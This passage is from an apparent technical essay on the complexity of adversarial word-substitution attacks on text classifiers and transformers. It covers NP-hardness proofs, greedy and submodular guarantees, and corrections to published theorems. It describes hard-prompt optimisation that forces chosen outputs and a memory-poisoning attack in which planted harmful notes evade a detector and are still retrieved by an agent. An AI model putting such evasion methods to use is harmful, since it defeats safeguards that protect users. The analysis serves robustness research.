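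A similar construction works for text and generalises the one for vertex cover. The text has one word per set, and the network has one ReLU per element. Each ReLU outputs 1 until the attacker replaces a word whose set contains its element. Suppose word 1 covers elements *a* and *b*, word 2 covers *b* and *c*, and word 3 covers *c* and *d*. To flip the prediction, the attacker has to replace words 1 and 3, because only word 1 covers *a* and only word 3 covers *d*. In general, the smallest number of edits that flips the prediction equals the smallest number of sets that together cover every element.

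In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cover at most (1 − ε) ln *n* times the size of the smallest, where *n* is the number of elements and ε is any fixed number above zero. For a thousand elements, ln *n* is about 6.9. If five edits were enough to fool such a classifier, an algorithm that guaranteed only a factor of 6.9 could use about 35.

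Set cover also suggests why the edit budget *m* is an exponent in the running time of Yang and colleagues' enumeration. Complexity theorists conjecture that no algorithm can find a cover of *m* sets in time *f*(*m*) multiplied by a fixed power of the input's length, for any function *f*. Barceló and colleagues use the same branch of complexity theory to show that, under a similar conjecture, the minimum-change problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided their weights have few digits.

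The situation is worse for an attacker who wants to approximate the best *score*. Suppose the 3-SAT classifier's score is the number of satisfied clauses, and every clause has three different variables. An attacker who replaces each word with probability 1/2 satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, and therefore 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad, who proved the 16/17 limit for maximum cut, also proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the maximum above 7/8 is NP-hard.

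Adding one more ReLU removes even this guarantee. Suppose the score is ReLU(1 − *u*₁ − *u*₂ − *u*₃), with one term for each clause of the formula, so that it is 1 if the text satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise. An algorithm with any approximation ratio above zero would have to find a text that scores 1 whenever one exists, which would solve 3-SAT. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time search can guarantee any positive fraction of the best score on ReLU networks in general. The guarantees of 87.8% and 63.7% for signed sums of vectors depend on the form of those scores.

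### Transformers and prompts

BERT and today's large language models are transformers. A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Its attention layers compute a weighted average of the vectors at other positions for each position, and its feedforward layers then apply units such as ReLUs to each result.

A transformer can therefore imitate the 3-SAT classifier. An attention layer averages the word vectors, which combines the values of all the variables in one vector, and a feedforward layer computes the clause units. Word-substitution attacks on transformers are therefore NP-hard as well. BERT uses a smoothed version of the ReLU, but the two are almost identical when the weights are large.

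Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved a hardness result for prompts, the instructions that users place in front of a query. A "hard" prompt consists of ordinary tokens, whereas a "soft" prompt consists of vectors that a training algorithm can adjust freely. Their problem has four inputs:

- a transformer
- a list of queries with the desired answers
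- a limit on the average loss
- a limit on the prompt's length, which is polynomial in the length of the answers

The question is whether some prompt within the length limit brings the loss on these queries down to the required level. The loss on one query is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the desired answer, so a loss of at most ln 2 means that the model gives that answer with probability at least one half.

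Yu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even with only one query and one answer. It remains NP-complete if the model always picks the most probable next token. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is therefore NP-hard. As far as they know, theirs is the first complexity result for hard prompts.

The one-query case also covers an attacker who wants a model to give a particular answer and can put any text before the query. This attacker has more freedom than one who substitutes words, because the prompt doesn't have to resemble an original text.

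This freedom also means that the proof can't represent each variable by a word at a fixed position, so Yu and colleagues use token frequencies instead. Their vocabulary has one token for each of the *N* variables and one for each clause. A variable is true if its token makes up at least 1/*N* of the text and false if the token is almost absent. With six variables, a prompt made of equal parts of tokens 1 and 4 makes variables 1 and 4 true and the other four false.

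The attention layer averages over the text to get each token's share of it, and ReLUs turn the shares into values close to true or false. The desired answer lists the clause tokens in a fixed order. At each step, the model gives the correct next token a high probability only if the corresponding clause is true, so a single false clause makes the loss too high. Assignments that make all variables true or all false need a separate, quick check.

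The theorem holds, but some details of the printed proof need correcting. The attention weights are larger for tokens that match the last one, so they don't produce the plain average that the next step uses. Setting the matrices that determine these weights to zero fixes this. The proof also ignores part of a penalty that keeps the answer in order, and the penalty's constant is too small for some formulas. A larger constant and more repetitions of each token solve both problems, and the prompt's length remains polynomial.

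### A proof from lattices

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, considers AI agents that store notes and later retrieve the ones most similar to a user's query. An attacker who plants a harmful note wants it to be similar enough to the query for the agent to retrieve it, but not so similar that a detector flags it. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

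Given an encoder, a query, a starting note, an edit budget and two similarity thresholds, the problem is to decide whether some note within the edit budget has a similarity between the two thresholds. Gowda's Proposition 15 is that this problem is NP-hard. The proof attempts a reduction from the closest vector problem, which is to find the combination of given basis vectors, with whole-number coefficients, that is closest to a given target.

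Gowda assigns one token to each basis vector and uses an encoder that sums the vectors of the tokens in a note. A token is either present or absent, so every coefficient is 0 or 1, whereas the closest vector problem allows any integer. With basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and target (5, −3), the best combination is the target itself, with coefficients 5 and −3, but the encoder can output only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

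A finite vocabulary could encode the missing coefficients in binary. For each basis vector *b*, it would need tokens for *b*, 2*b*, 4*b* and so on, and for their negatives. The coefficient 5 would then be written as 4 + 1, and −3 as −2 − 1. The best coefficients have at most polynomially many binary digits, so the vocabulary would stay reasonably small.

But this wouldn't complete the proof. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it gives (5, −3) and (10, −6) the same score, while the closest vector problem depends on distance. The encoder's ReLU also turns negative coordinates into 0, and the proof never sets the edit budget. As printed, the proof doesn't establish that the problem is NP-hard.

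The proposition is still true, because the 3-SAT construction proves it. In this construction, a variable is true if its token appears in the note. The encoder turns the note into the vector (*U* + 0.1, 1), where *U* is the number of violated clauses, and the query's vector is (0, 1). The cosine similarity is about 0.995 if the note satisfies every clause and at most 0.68 otherwise. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.999, the attacker succeeds only if the note satisfies the formula. The starting note can consist of one filler word per variable, with an edit budget large enough to replace them all.

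### Worst-case networks and trained models

In all of these proofs, the person writing the proof chooses the network and encodes the 3-SAT formula in its weights. A longer formula requires a larger network, and in Yu and colleagues' proof it also requires a larger vocabulary and longer word vectors. Real classifiers get their weights from training, and none of the proofs shows that training produces weights like these.

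NP-hardness describes how running time grows as problems get larger without limit, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single trained model. BERT, for example, has a fixed vocabulary and accepts at most 512 tokens, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Trying them all would take far too long, but that doesn't rule out a faster method for this particular model.

Katz and colleagues show that verifying a trained network can take far less work than the worst case. They tested their verification program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of active and inactive units could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex proved several safety properties while considering only a small fraction of those cases. It also checked whether small changes to an input could alter one network's advice. For one input,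 proving that they could not took 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for changes of up to 0.1, and 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their own analysis.

NP-hardness also does not protect a model from attack. It concerns only the worst case, so an attack can still succeed on most inputs. Yang and colleagues' attack on BERT succeeded on nearly nine in ten film reviews. Most attackers also need only some text that changes the label, which can be much easier to find than the best one. Yu and colleagues similarly note that their result concerns the best possible prompt, while gradient methods usually stop at one that is only better than its close neighbours.

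Gowda's experiments used a greedy search with just over 60 synonym pairs to find versions of harmful notes that the detector would miss. Across three types of attack, the search succeeded for 80% to 100% of the notes, with an average of 3.8 to 5.1 substitutions per note. The agent retrieved the altered notes as often as the originals.

To use computational hardness as a defence, a developer would need a classifier for which adversarial texts are hard to find on *typical* inputs. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee this, because the hard cases may be rare. Cryptography relies on problems that researchers believe are hard in typical cases.

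## When does greedy substitution come with a guarantee?

Unless P = NP, no efficient search has a guarantee on every ReLU network, since some scores stay at 0 until the attacker has made every necessary substitution. Greedy search does have a guarantee when the score has diminishing returns, meaning that a substitution adds less to the score the more substitutions the attacker has already made. It then always reaches at least about 63% or 50% of the best score, depending on which sets of edits the rules allow. Papers on attacks sometimes give the wrong percentage.

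### Monotone and submodular scores

A set function *f* assigns a number to every set of items. Here the items are possible edits, and *f*(*S*) is the score after the attacker makes the edits in *S*. The function is monotone if adding an item never lowers it. It is submodular if adding an item *e* to a set *Y* never gains more than adding it to a smaller set *X* contained in *Y*:

$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y).$$

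The score in the three-word example has both properties. Adding A to the original text raises the score by 1 because it switches on feature *a*. Adding A after Q also raises the score by 1, but adding it after P changes nothing because P has already switched on *a*. Each feature counts only once, so a substitution never adds more to the score as the set of substitutions grows.

Lei and colleagues list an equivalent condition that involves only two edits at a time. Whatever edits have already been made, adding two more must never gain more than the sum of what each would gain if added alone. A classifier that reacts only when two particular substitutes appear together violates this condition, because neither substitute gains anything alone.

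The guarantees below rest on one inequality. For any two sets *S* and *T*,

$$f(T) \;\le\; f(S) + \sum_{t \in T \setminus S} \big[f(S \cup \{t\}) - f(S)\big].$$

This follows from adding the items of *T* to *S* one at a time. The final score is at least *f*(*T*) because *f* is monotone. Each item raises the score by at most as much as it would if added to *S* first, because *f* is submodular. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, note that the converse also holds: a function that satisfies this inequality for all *S* and *T* must be monotone and submodular.

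### Why greedy search reaches 63%

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved the best-known guarantee for greedy search. It applies when *f* is monotone and submodular, the empty set scores 0, and the only restriction is a limit of *m* chosen items.

Let *T* be the best set of *m* items and *Sᵢ* the set that greedy search has chosen after *i* steps. The gap is *f*(*T*) − *f*(*Sᵢ*).

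1. By the inequality, the separate gains from adding each item of *T* to *Sᵢ* sum to at least the gap.
2. *T* has *m* items, so at least one of them gains at least 1/*m* of the gap.
3. Greedy search adds the item with the largest gain, so it also closes at least 1/*m* of the gap.
4. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*m* of the gap, and *m* steps leave at most (1 − 1/*m*)ᵐ of the original gap, which was *f*(*T*).

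The result is

$$f(S_m) \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^m\right] f(T) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) f(T).$$

| Items allowed, *m* | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% |
| no limit | 63.2% |

The same argument also applies when greedy search makes more edits than the solution it is compared with. After 2*m* steps, greedy search reaches at least 86% of the best score possible with *m* edits, and after 3*m* steps at least 95%.

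These bounds can't be improved for greedy search. An example for *m* = 2 is a classifier with four features in a two-by-two grid, each worth 1 point. Three words have one substitute each. The first switches on the top row, the second the bottom row, and the third the left column. Switching on both rows scores 4, the maximum. But each substitute gains 2 points at first, so greedy search may start with the column, after which either row adds only one new feature. It then ends with 3 points, exactly 75% of the maximum. Making the left-hand features worth slightly more forces greedy search to start with the column.

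### Limits for every efficient algorithm

Feige (1998) showed in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that a cleverer algorithm can't guarantee much more. He studied the problem of choosing *k* sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible, and proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum above 1 − 1/*e* unless P = NP.

Feige's result applies to attacks on the set-cover classifier from the previous section, which has one word per set and one ReLU per element. If the score is the number of ReLUs that output 0 and the edit budget is *k*, the attacker has to solve Feige's problem.

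Feige's proof uses larger versions of the two-by-two grid. Each point has many coordinates with *k* possible values each, and each set contains all the points with a particular value in a particular coordinate. The *k* sets that fix the same coordinate at its *k* different values cover every point, while *k* sets that fix different coordinates overlap and cover only 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the points, the same fraction as in the greedy bound. Feige links many such grids to a logical formula. If the formula is satisfiable, some choice of sets covers every point. If every assignment violates at least a certain share of the clauses, no choice covers much more than 63%. An algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish these two cases, which is NP-hard.

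There is also a limit on what a search can achieve with a given number of evaluations. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed a search that tries every possible set of *q* items as a starting point and completes each one greedily. With *n* items to choose from, this takes on the order of *n*^(*q*+1) evaluations. For *m* = 5, their formula gives these guarantees:

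| Items chosen by enumeration, *q* | Order of evaluations | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *n* | 67.2% |
| 1 | *n*² | 74.7% |
| 2 | *n*³ | 82.2% |
| 3 | *n*⁴ | 90% |
| 4 | *n*⁵ | 100% |

They proved that no algorithm with the same order of evaluations can guarantee more. This limit concerns the number of evaluations, so it would hold even if P = NP, and it applies directly to black-box attackers.

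### When the items are word positions

Lei and colleagues apply these results to text by treating word positions as the items. Their *f*(*S*) is the best score the attacker can reach by substituting only words at the positions in *S*. This function is always monotone, because allowing the attacker to change another word never removes an option. The edit budget limits only the number of positions, so if *f* is also submodular, greedy search over positions has the 63% guarantee.

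Computing *f*(*S*) is difficult. With *T* substitutes per word, enumeration takes (*T* + 1)^|*S*| evaluations. When *S* contains every position, computing *f*(*S*) means solving the attack problem without an edit budget, which is NP-hard.

For a text with 20 replaceable words, eight substitutes for each, and a budget of five edits, greedy search over positions evaluates up to 952,144 altered texts. That is far fewer than the 528 million in the full search space, but the number of texts this greedy search evaluates grows about ninefold with each additional edit. A search that makes the best single substitution at each step and keeps it evaluates 720.

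In Claim 1, Lei and colleagues state that greedy methods reach 1 − 1/*e* of the best score "in polynomial time" if *f* is submodular. The proof in their appendix relies on the 1978 theorem and doesn't count the work of evaluating *f*. This omission makes the claim false for a black-box attacker. Suppose a text has 100 words with two substitutes each, and one of each pair is right, but the attacker doesn't know which. The score is the number of replaced words, capped at 30 unless every replacement is right. Then *f*(*S*) is the number of positions in *S*, which is monotone and submodular, and the best score is 100. To score even 31, the attacker must guess 31 right substitutes at once, and the scores give no hint about which they are. Each guess has a 1 in 2³¹ chance of succeeding, about one in two billion. For longer texts of the same kind, the number of guesses needed grows exponentially.

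Greedy search can keep a guarantee without exact values if it still finds a fairly good next item at each step. Goundan and Schulz prove that if each step achieves at least half of the largest available gain, greedy search reaches at least 1 − *e*^(−1/2), or about 39%, of the optimum, because each step closes at least 1/(2*m*) of the remaining gap. The search has to approximate the *gain* well, which is harder than approximating the score. If the current score is 10 and the best next item would raise it to 11, a score estimate that is off by 10% could miss the improvement.

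Claim 1 doesn't cover the attacks that Lei and colleagues tested, because they don't compute *f* over all the chosen positions. The greedy attack they took from earlier work makes one substitution at a time. Their own faster version uses the gradient to select five words, tries every combination of their substitutes, and then repeats. With up to 15 substitutes per word, plus the original word, one round could involve 16⁵ texts, about a million.

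The choice of items also affects whether the score is submodular. In the three-word example, the score is submodular over substitutions but not over positions. If the attacker can already change word 3, allowing changes to word 1 as well raises the best score by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5. If the attacker can already change words 2 and 3, allowing changes to word 1 raises the best score by 1, from 2.5 to 3.5. Greedy search over positions still finds the best text here, but only because its last step compares all 12 texts.

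### When the items are substitutions

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead treats each pair of a position and a substitute as an item, so "like" at position 2 and "like" at position 4 are different items. Evaluating a permitted set of items takes one query, because the set specifies the whole text.

The drawback is an additional rule that the attacker may choose at most one substitute for each position. This is called a partition matroid. A matroid is a rule under which every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and a smaller permitted set can always gain some new item from a larger one and remain permitted.

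Under this rule, greedy search no longer has the 63% guarantee. In the three-word example, it starts with P, the best single substitution. After that, adding A or B gains nothing, and the rule forbids adding Q because P already replaces word 3. Greedy search stops with a score of 2, which is 57% of the 3.5 that A, B and Q score together.

Increasing the weight *w* of feature *c* lowers the ratio. When *w* is below 2, greedy search still starts with P and ends with a score of 2, while the best score is 2 + *w*. The ratio is 53% at *w* = 1.8 and approaches 50% as *w* approaches 2.

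It can't fall any lower. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that greedy search guarantees at least half of the best score under any matroid. For word substitutions without an edit budget, the proof is short. Let *S* be the set that greedy search ends with and *T* the best permitted set, and compare them word by word:

- If greedy search changed the word, its substitute gained at least as much at that moment as the one in *T* would have. By submodularity, *T*'s substitute would gain no more if added to *S* at the end.
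- If greedy search left the word unchanged, *T*'s substitute would gain nothing at the end, or the search would have continued.

The gains from adding each of *T*'s substitutes to *S* separately therefore sum to at most *f*(*S*), greedy search's total gain. The inequality from the start of this section then gives *f*(*T*) ≤ 2*f*(*S*), so greedy search achieves at least half of the best score.

An edit budget doesn't lower this guarantee, because limits on nested groups of items, such as at most one substitute per word and at most *m* in the whole text, form a single matroid (which Goundan and Schulz call a laminar matroid).

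Without an edit budget, the proof doesn't depend on the order of the words either. Goundan and Schulz describe a "locally greedy" search that goes through the groups in any fixed order, chooses the best item in each, and still guarantees at least half the maximum score. This covers word importance ranking, which orders the words once and then substitutes them in that order, if it always picks the substitute with the largest gain. For 20 words with eight substitutes each, choosing the substitutes takes 160 queries, plus those needed for the ranking, compared with up to 1,680 for full greedy search. The order can still affect the result. In the three-word example, going from word 1 to word 3 finds A, B and Q, while starting with word 3 leads to P and a score of 2.

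Liu and colleagues state that greedy search achieves a ratio of 1 − 1/*e* for this problem if the score is monotone and submodular. The three-word example contradicts this. They cite the first of two 1978 papers by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, which covers only the case where the constraint is a limit on the number of items. The result for matroids is in the second paper. They also cite *Greedy Maximization of Functions with Bounded Curvature under Partition Matroid Constraints* (Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues, 2018), whose introduction gives the correct ratio of 1/2.

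The guarantee is stronger when substitutions reduce one another's gains only slightly. Curvature, written α, is the largest share of its gain that an item can lose once the search has chosen others. For monotone submodular scores, it lies between 0 and 1. Goundan and Schulz cite a 1984 result that greedy search under a matroid achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best possible score. In the three-word example, A loses its entire gain after P, so α is 1 and the guarantee is one half. If no substitution ever lost more than a fifth of its gain, the guarantee would be about 83%. At α = 0, the score is linear and greedy search finds the best possible score.

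Scores over substitutions often aren't monotone, because a badly chosen word can make the wrong label less likely. Friedrich and colleagues give an example where greedy search then does badly. It chooses a set of points in a network of arrows, and the score is the number of arrows leading out of the set. Many points have one arrow each to a central hub, and the hub has one arrow back to one of them. Every point scores 1 alone, so greedy search may start with the hub. The arrow from any point it adds later then stays inside the set, so the score never rises above 1. If *d* points are allowed, choosing *d* points other than the hub would score *d*. Greedy search therefore reaches only 1/*d* of the best score, even though the score is submodular.

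The proof of the one-half bound adds *T* to *S*, and the combined set may contain two substitutes for the same word. In the toy classifier, P and Q together can switch on all three features, but a real classifier can't take two words in one position, so the score of these impossible sets has to be defined separately. Liu and colleagues set it to 0 when they derive a guarantee for their own search method. This makes the score non-monotone, since adding Q to P lowers it from 2 to 0. If word 3 had a third substitute, R, the score would no longer be submodular either, because adding Q to P would lower it by 2, but adding Q to the already impossible set of P and R would leave it at 0. The one-half guarantee therefore needs a different definition for these sets, one that keeps the score monotone and submodular.

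### Getting back to 63%

In 2011, Gruia Călinescu and colleagues restored the 1 − 1/*e* guarantee under a matroid with a more elaborate algorithm called continuous greedy. It gives every substitution a probability, starting at 0, and gradually raises the probabilities of the substitutions in whichever permitted set currently increases the expected score fastest. At the end, it uses the probabilities to draw a permitted set. The proof resembles the one for ordinary greedy search, but with infinitely many tiny steps.

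In the three-word example, P at first increases the expected score faster than Q, at a rate of 2 compared with 1.5. The algorithm therefore raises the probabilities of A, B and P together. P's rate falls as A and B become more likely. A quarter of the way through, it reaches 1.5, and the algorithm switches to Q for the rest. At the end, A and B each have a probability of 100%, P has 25% and Q has 75%. Drawing the substitute for word 3 with these probabilities gives the best text, which scores 3.5, three times out of four. The average score is 3.125, or 89% of the best.

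The standard version of the algorithm estimates the expected score by sampling each item independently, so it sometimes draws two substitutes for the same word. An attacker can't submit such a set to a text classifier, so the algorithm is hard to use as an attack without changes.

Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, reach the same ratio more simply. They run greedy search and then local search, which can also exchange items, but both use an auxiliary score instead of the real one. For problems like the three-word example, the auxiliary score gives some extra credit when several items switch on the same feature, so adding A and B after P still raises it. The search can then exchange P for Q without losing *a* or *b*, which produces the best text. With the real score, it would stop at P, because adding A or B gains nothing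 and exchanging P for Q at that point lowers the score from 2 to 1.5.

Deterministic algorithms took longer than randomized ones to beat an approximation ratio of one half. Buchbinder, Feldman and Garg (2018) gave the first one that did, with a ratio of 0.5008, in *Deterministic (1/2+ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid*.

### A guaranteed score may not change the label

In the three-word example, greedy search scores 2, which meets the one-half guarantee but is below the flip threshold of 3. An evaluator relying on greedy search would therefore wrongly count the input as robust. A 63% guarantee wouldn't ensure a flip either, because 63% of the optimal score of 3.5 is about 2.2.

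The same problem arises with probabilities. A two-label classifier's prediction flips when the probability of the wrong label exceeds 0.5. If that probability starts near 0, a ratio of one half never guarantees success, because half of a probability is at most 0.5. With a ratio of 1 − 1/*e*, success is guaranteed only if the best text gives the wrong label a probability above 0.79.

The proofs assume a starting score of 0, so if the probability starts at a higher value *p*₀, the guarantee applies to the increase from *p*₀. Greedy search with a ratio of one half then reaches at least the midpoint between *p*₀ and the best probability. This guarantees a flipped prediction only if *p*₀ and the best probability add up to more than 1.

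A ratio calculated from the raw scores can be misleading because it depends on where the scale starts and how it is stretched. The table shows the three-word example with its original score, with 10 added to the score, and with the score converted to a probability by a logistic function that equals 0.5 at the flip threshold of 3.

| Score used | Original text | Greedy search's text | Best text | Ratio of scores | Ratio of increases |
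|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 57% | 57% |
| Original plus 10 | 10 | 12 | 13.5 | 89% | 57% |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.622 | 43% | 39% |

Greedy search finds the same text in all three rows, because changing the scale doesn't change which substitution is best at each step. Adding 10 makes the ratio of scores look much better without improving the attack. Multiplying the score by a positive constant would leave both ratios unchanged. Converting the score to a probability lowers the ratio of increases below one half, which would be impossible if the probability were still monotone and submodular. An attacker who maximises a logit, the raw number from which a classifier computes a probability, may therefore have a guarantee that doesn't hold for the probability.

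Stretching the scale can also create a guarantee that is almost worthless. If every added item raises a set function's score, we can list the function's distinct values from lowest to highest and replace them with 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each step up the list then adds more than all the later steps combined, so the new score is submodular even if the old one was not. Greedy search makes the same choices as before, but it now has the 63% guarantee if the only constraint is a limit on the number of items. When there are many distinct values, the best new score is close to 1, so the guarantee rules out only the two lowest values on the list.

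## Are text classifiers submodular in practice?

The guarantees for greedy search apply only to scores with diminishing returns. Lei and colleagues published two theorems stating that certain neural networks have such scores. Theorem 1, about convolutional networks, is false as stated, because the three-word example meets its conditions but isn't submodular over word positions. Theorem 2, about recurrent networks, is correct but covers only networks with a single hidden unit. The main published test on trained classifiers found submodularity for one of 300 inputs, but the test was so strict that it reveals little about how far the other 299 were from submodular.

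### The theorem for convolutional networks

A convolutional network for text slides a set of filters along the text. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the vectors of *h* consecutive words, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as ReLU. It then moves forward by *s* words (the stride). The network keeps only each filter's highest output across the text (max pooling), and the score is a weighted sum of these maxima.

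As before, *f*(*S*) is the best score the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in *S*. Theorem 1 states that *f* is submodular under these conditions:

- The windows don't overlap, so *s* is at least *h*.
- The weights in the final sum are all zero or positive.
- No substitute gives any filter a lower weighted sum than the original word does.
- The activation function never falls as its input rises. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid function all qualify.
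- The score is the final sum itself. The network has no softmax, which would turn scores into probabilities, and no dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

The proof starts from the fact that the higher a maximum already is, the less a given new value can raise it. Suppose a filter's highest output so far is 5, and a new substitute produces an output of 7. The maximum rises by 2. If earlier substitutions had raised it to 6, the same substitute would add only 1, and if they had raised it to 8, it would add nothing. Each filter's maximum output therefore has diminishing returns, and so does a sum of these maxima with non-negative weights.

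When each window holds one word, this argument correctly shows that the score is submodular over *substitutions*. It fails when Lei and colleagues extend it to positions, where the attacker can pick new substitutes each time the set of positions changes.

### A counterexample with three words

The three-word classifier is a network of this kind. It has one filter for each of the features *a*, *b* and *c*, windows of one word, and output weights of 1, 1 and 1.5. The original words produce 0 on every filter, so no substitute can lower one. All the conditions hold, and the best scores are:

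| Positions the attacker may change | Best substitutions | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 |
| 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 |
| 3 | P | 2 |
| 1, 2 | A, B | 2 |
| 1, 3 | A, Q | 2.5 |
| 2, 3 | B, Q | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | A, B, Q | 3.5 |

One of the equivalent definitions of submodularity that Lei and colleagues list is that, for any two sets *S* and *T*,

$$f(S) + f(T) \;\ge\; f(S \cup T) + f(S \cap T).$$

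For *S* = {1, 3} and *T* = {2, 3}, the left side is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.0 and the right side is 3.5 + 2 = 5.5. So *f* isn't submodular, and Theorem 1 is false. This counterexample doesn't come from a published paper, and a search of the preprint server arXiv found no correction to the theorem.

The proof mistakenly assumes that the best substitutes for a set of positions are still the best when the attacker can also change other positions. In the example, the best substitute for word 3 is P if the attacker can change only that word, but Q if the attacker can also change word 2.

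The proof's formulas replace the difference between two best scores with the largest gain over all choices of substitutes, which can be a different number. If the attacker can already change word 3, allowing changes to word 1 as well raises the best score by only 0.5, but the largest gain is 1, from adding A to Q. If the attacker can also change word 2, both quantities are 1. The proof therefore compares 1 with 1 instead of 0.5 with 1.

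The theorem holds when each word has one substitute and each window covers one word. No substitute lowers any filter's output, so using every available substitute is optimal for the attacker, and the best text for a larger set keeps all the substitutions from the smaller one. The same is true when words have several substitutes, if one substitute for each word is at least as good as the others on every filter.

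When words have several possible substitutes, the score is still monotone and submodular over substitutions, so greedy search reaches at least half of the best possible increase, rather than 63%. The score keeps these properties even for sets with two substitutes for one word, because each filter can take its maximum over all the chosen substitutes.

### Windows of more than one word

The theorem can fail when a window holds two words, even if each word has only one substitute. Suppose each original word contributes 0 to a filter, each substitute contributes 1, and the filter outputs ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). This filter detects a two-word phrase. Either substitute alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1. The second substitution raises the output more than the first, which violates submodularity even though the example meets every condition of the theorem.

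Lei and colleagues call wider windows "essentially the same" as one-word windows because the windows don't overlap. They treat each window as one item. This works when each word has only one substitute, but the edit budget then limits how many windows can change, rather than how many words.

People usually build convolutional networks for text because their filters can detect phrases, but a network with one-word windows and max pooling ignores word order. The convolutional network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments had three-word windows.

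### Removing evidence for the correct label

An attacker can add evidence for the wrong label or remove evidence for the correct one. Theorem 1 covers only attacks that add evidence, because it requires non-negative output weights, which prevent any feature from counting against the wrong label.

Removing evidence often has increasing returns under max pooling. Suppose a positive review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word is enough to raise a filter for praise to 1. The filter has a weight of −1 in the score for the negative label. If the attacker replaces one word with a blander one, the other keeps the filter at 1 and the score doesn't change. Replacing the second word as well raises it by 1. Greedy search therefore gets no signal that the first replacement was useful.

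Attacks that only add evidence can have the same problem if their substitutes share a side effect. Suppose two substitutes each switch on a different feature worth 1, but both also switch on a third feature worth −1.5. Either substitute alone lowers the score by 0.5, but together they raise it by 0.5 because the penalty applies only once.

The requirement that no substitute lower any filter's output is also hard to meet. If a substitute were equally likely to raise or lower the output of each of 100 filters, independently, it would lower none of them in only about one in 10³⁰ cases.

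### The theorem for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a hidden state after each one. With a single hidden unit, the state is one number:

$$h_t = \phi(w\,h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

Here *xₜ* is a number that the network computes from the vector of word *t*, and φ is the activation function. The score is the final state multiplied by a constant *y*. Theorem 2 states that *f* is submodular over positions if *w* and *y* are positive and φ is non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

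A simple case is φ(*z*) = min(*z*, 1), which caps the state at 1. Let *w* and *y* be 1, and let the state start at 0. The text has two words that each contribute 0, and each has a substitute that contributes 0.7. Changing either word alone raises the score from 0 to 0.7. Changing the other too raises it only to 1, a gain of 0.3.

The general proof works through the text one word at a time. Suppose the state so far has diminishing returns. The next word adds an amount that doesn't depend on the earlier words, so the sum still has diminishing returns. Applying φ preserves this because φ is concave, so the same increase produces a smaller gain from a higher starting point. Lei and colleagues express the same idea in a lemma, which states that raising an intermediate state by a fixed amount changes the final state less when the attacker has already changed more of the other words.

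This theorem still holds when each word has several possible substitutes. A word affects the rest of the computation only through the single number *xₜ*, and a larger *xₜ* never lowers the score. The best substitute for a word is therefore the one with the largest *xₜ*, whatever else the attacker changes, so the best substitutes for a set of words remain the best when more words are added to the set. The proof contains the same faulty step as the proof of Theorem 1, but here the conclusion is still correct.

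The single hidden unit is essential. Three units are enough to reproduce the three-word example, with each unit computing the same capped sum for one feature and output weights of 1, 1 and 1.5. In that network, *f* isn't submodular over positions, even though the weights are positive and the activation is concave and non-decreasing.

Common activation functions don't meet the concavity condition either. ReLU is convex, and tanh and sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs. A network that uses tanh would meet the condition only if the inputs to tanh were never negative.

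### The networks in the experiments

Neither theorem covers the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked. Their recurrent classifier was an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the state keeps, and it had 512 hidden units. In the preprint's abstract, they state that the networks are submodular "under simplifying assumption". They left those words out of the conference version's abstract, where they state that "some popular neural network text classifiers" are submodular.

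Their comparison of search methods might seem to offer indirect evidence about trained networks. On the convolutional network, with up to 20% of the words changed, their own search over five words at a time succeeded much more often than greedy search with one substitution at a time:

| Texts | One substitution at a time | Five words at a time |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 45.3% |
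| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 55.9% |

This is what we would expect if some substitutions worked only in combination, but Lei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to dropout. They left it on during the attack, randomly switching off 5% of the network's units, and the resulting noise could hide the gain from a single substitution. With dropout on, the same text can also get different scores in different queries, so the score isn't strictly a set function.

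### One submodular case in 300

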